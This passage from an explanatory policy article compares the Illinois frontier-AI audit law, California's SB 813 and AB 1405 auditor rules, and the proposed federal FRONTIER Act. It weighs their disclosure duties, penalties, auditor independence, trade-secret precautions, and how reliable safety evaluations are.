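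| **What the public sees** | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No required report on any model | Summary and redacted report at least every six months |
| **After a bad finding** | Report goes to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties | No required response | Developer must reply in writing; imminent danger goes to the Commerce Secretary |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audit duty covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and that no earlier American law had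 required such audits.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its frontier AI framework, a document the company itself writes to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If the company promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it did. But the company might still pass if the tests were too easy. Federal inspections of genetic-testing laboratories have the same limitation.

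Even so, a compliance audit would include the general check on safety commitments that OpenAI's November agreements lack. But the penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company that must have an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The company may worry more about customers and investors reading the published summary.

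### California: a register that developers can ignore

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to undergo a review. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". It also states that no developer has to hire one or have an audit to operate in California.

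The California law is more accurately described as a "voluntary flexible framework" than as a "landmark law", though the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, uses both phrases. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted version does not. The approved organizations must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they do not have to report what they found at a particular company.

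A developer might still want an audit as evidence in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives a careful company some reason to pay for an audit, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to have one.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version of the bill, which barred conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosures and had the state handle reports of misconduct. A registry should help developers find competent auditors and help the public judge them, but neither law gives auditors any right of access.

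### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the act, developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

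The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it had done or would do about the recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether this was adequate, and the developer would have to pass that opinion to the department within 30 days of receiving the original report. The developer would also publish a redacted version of the report. Officials could challenge excessive redactions, and the department would decide the dispute.

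This is a much stronger duty to respond than any developer has accepted voluntarily, but it is still mainly a duty to answer. The bill would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not replying. It does not directly penalise a developer that replies on time and rejects the advice, though the department could write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

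If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and defying it could cost up to $10 million a day.

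Much like the European panel, the verifier could raise the alarm but not compel action, because the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. The verifier would have two advantages, however. It would see the company's records before raising the alarm, and the law would require it to make the referral, whereas a majority of the European panel can suspect a serious risk and still decide to stay silent.

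The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. No committee vote had been reported by December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those it targets. If Congress passed the act before 2028, the Illinois audits might never start, and the largest developers would face a stricter federal review instead. But if Congress later weakened the federal audit, the states could not easily compensate.

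### Cost, leaks, dependent auditors and weak tests

Audits cost money and take engineers' time that might otherwise go to fixing faults. The bill's supporters reply that it covers only a few companies, and Representative Scott Franklin, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it covers a "handful" and would spare start-ups. That addresses the concern about small firms, and a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Overlapping audits could still waste effort, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois plans to accept equivalent federal requirements.

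A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem than their fees. The field is small, and some evaluators would have to refuse other business to qualify as independent. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by starting the licensed reviews a year after the department licenses the first verifier that can take on a client. Congress's auditors would then report each year on whether the market could meet demand.

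Developers also fear leaks of trade secrets or details that would help attackers. DLA Piper (2026) notes that auditors in Illinois must follow the developer's security protocols. Under the federal bill, a developer could make compliance auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. These precautions would reduce the risk, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the company disputed. The rules for licensed verifiers are better, because security measures would have to be "narrowly tailored" and the verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access.

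The objection that auditors depend on their clients is harder to answer. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer, and the FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on the result. SB 813 has a similar rule on payment. Auditors still have an incentive to stay on good terms with their clients under all of these rules. The federal bill would create an opposing incentive by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, including one they had carelessly failed to foresee.

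Reviewers in the EU have less reason to please the developer, because the Commission selects the panel and can appoint the experts who evaluate a model, and the developer has no vote on whether they are reappointed.

Critics can also argue that tests of AI models are too immature for the law to rely on. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies that the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could change their methods as the science improved, and the department would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete.

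King's reply addresses the risk of outdated rules, but verifiers would still need methods that work. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that a model will help to kill more than 50 people, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same records. The Illinois audit avoids this problem by checking only whether the company did what it promised. Its results will probably be more dependable, but they will reveal less about whether the model is safe.
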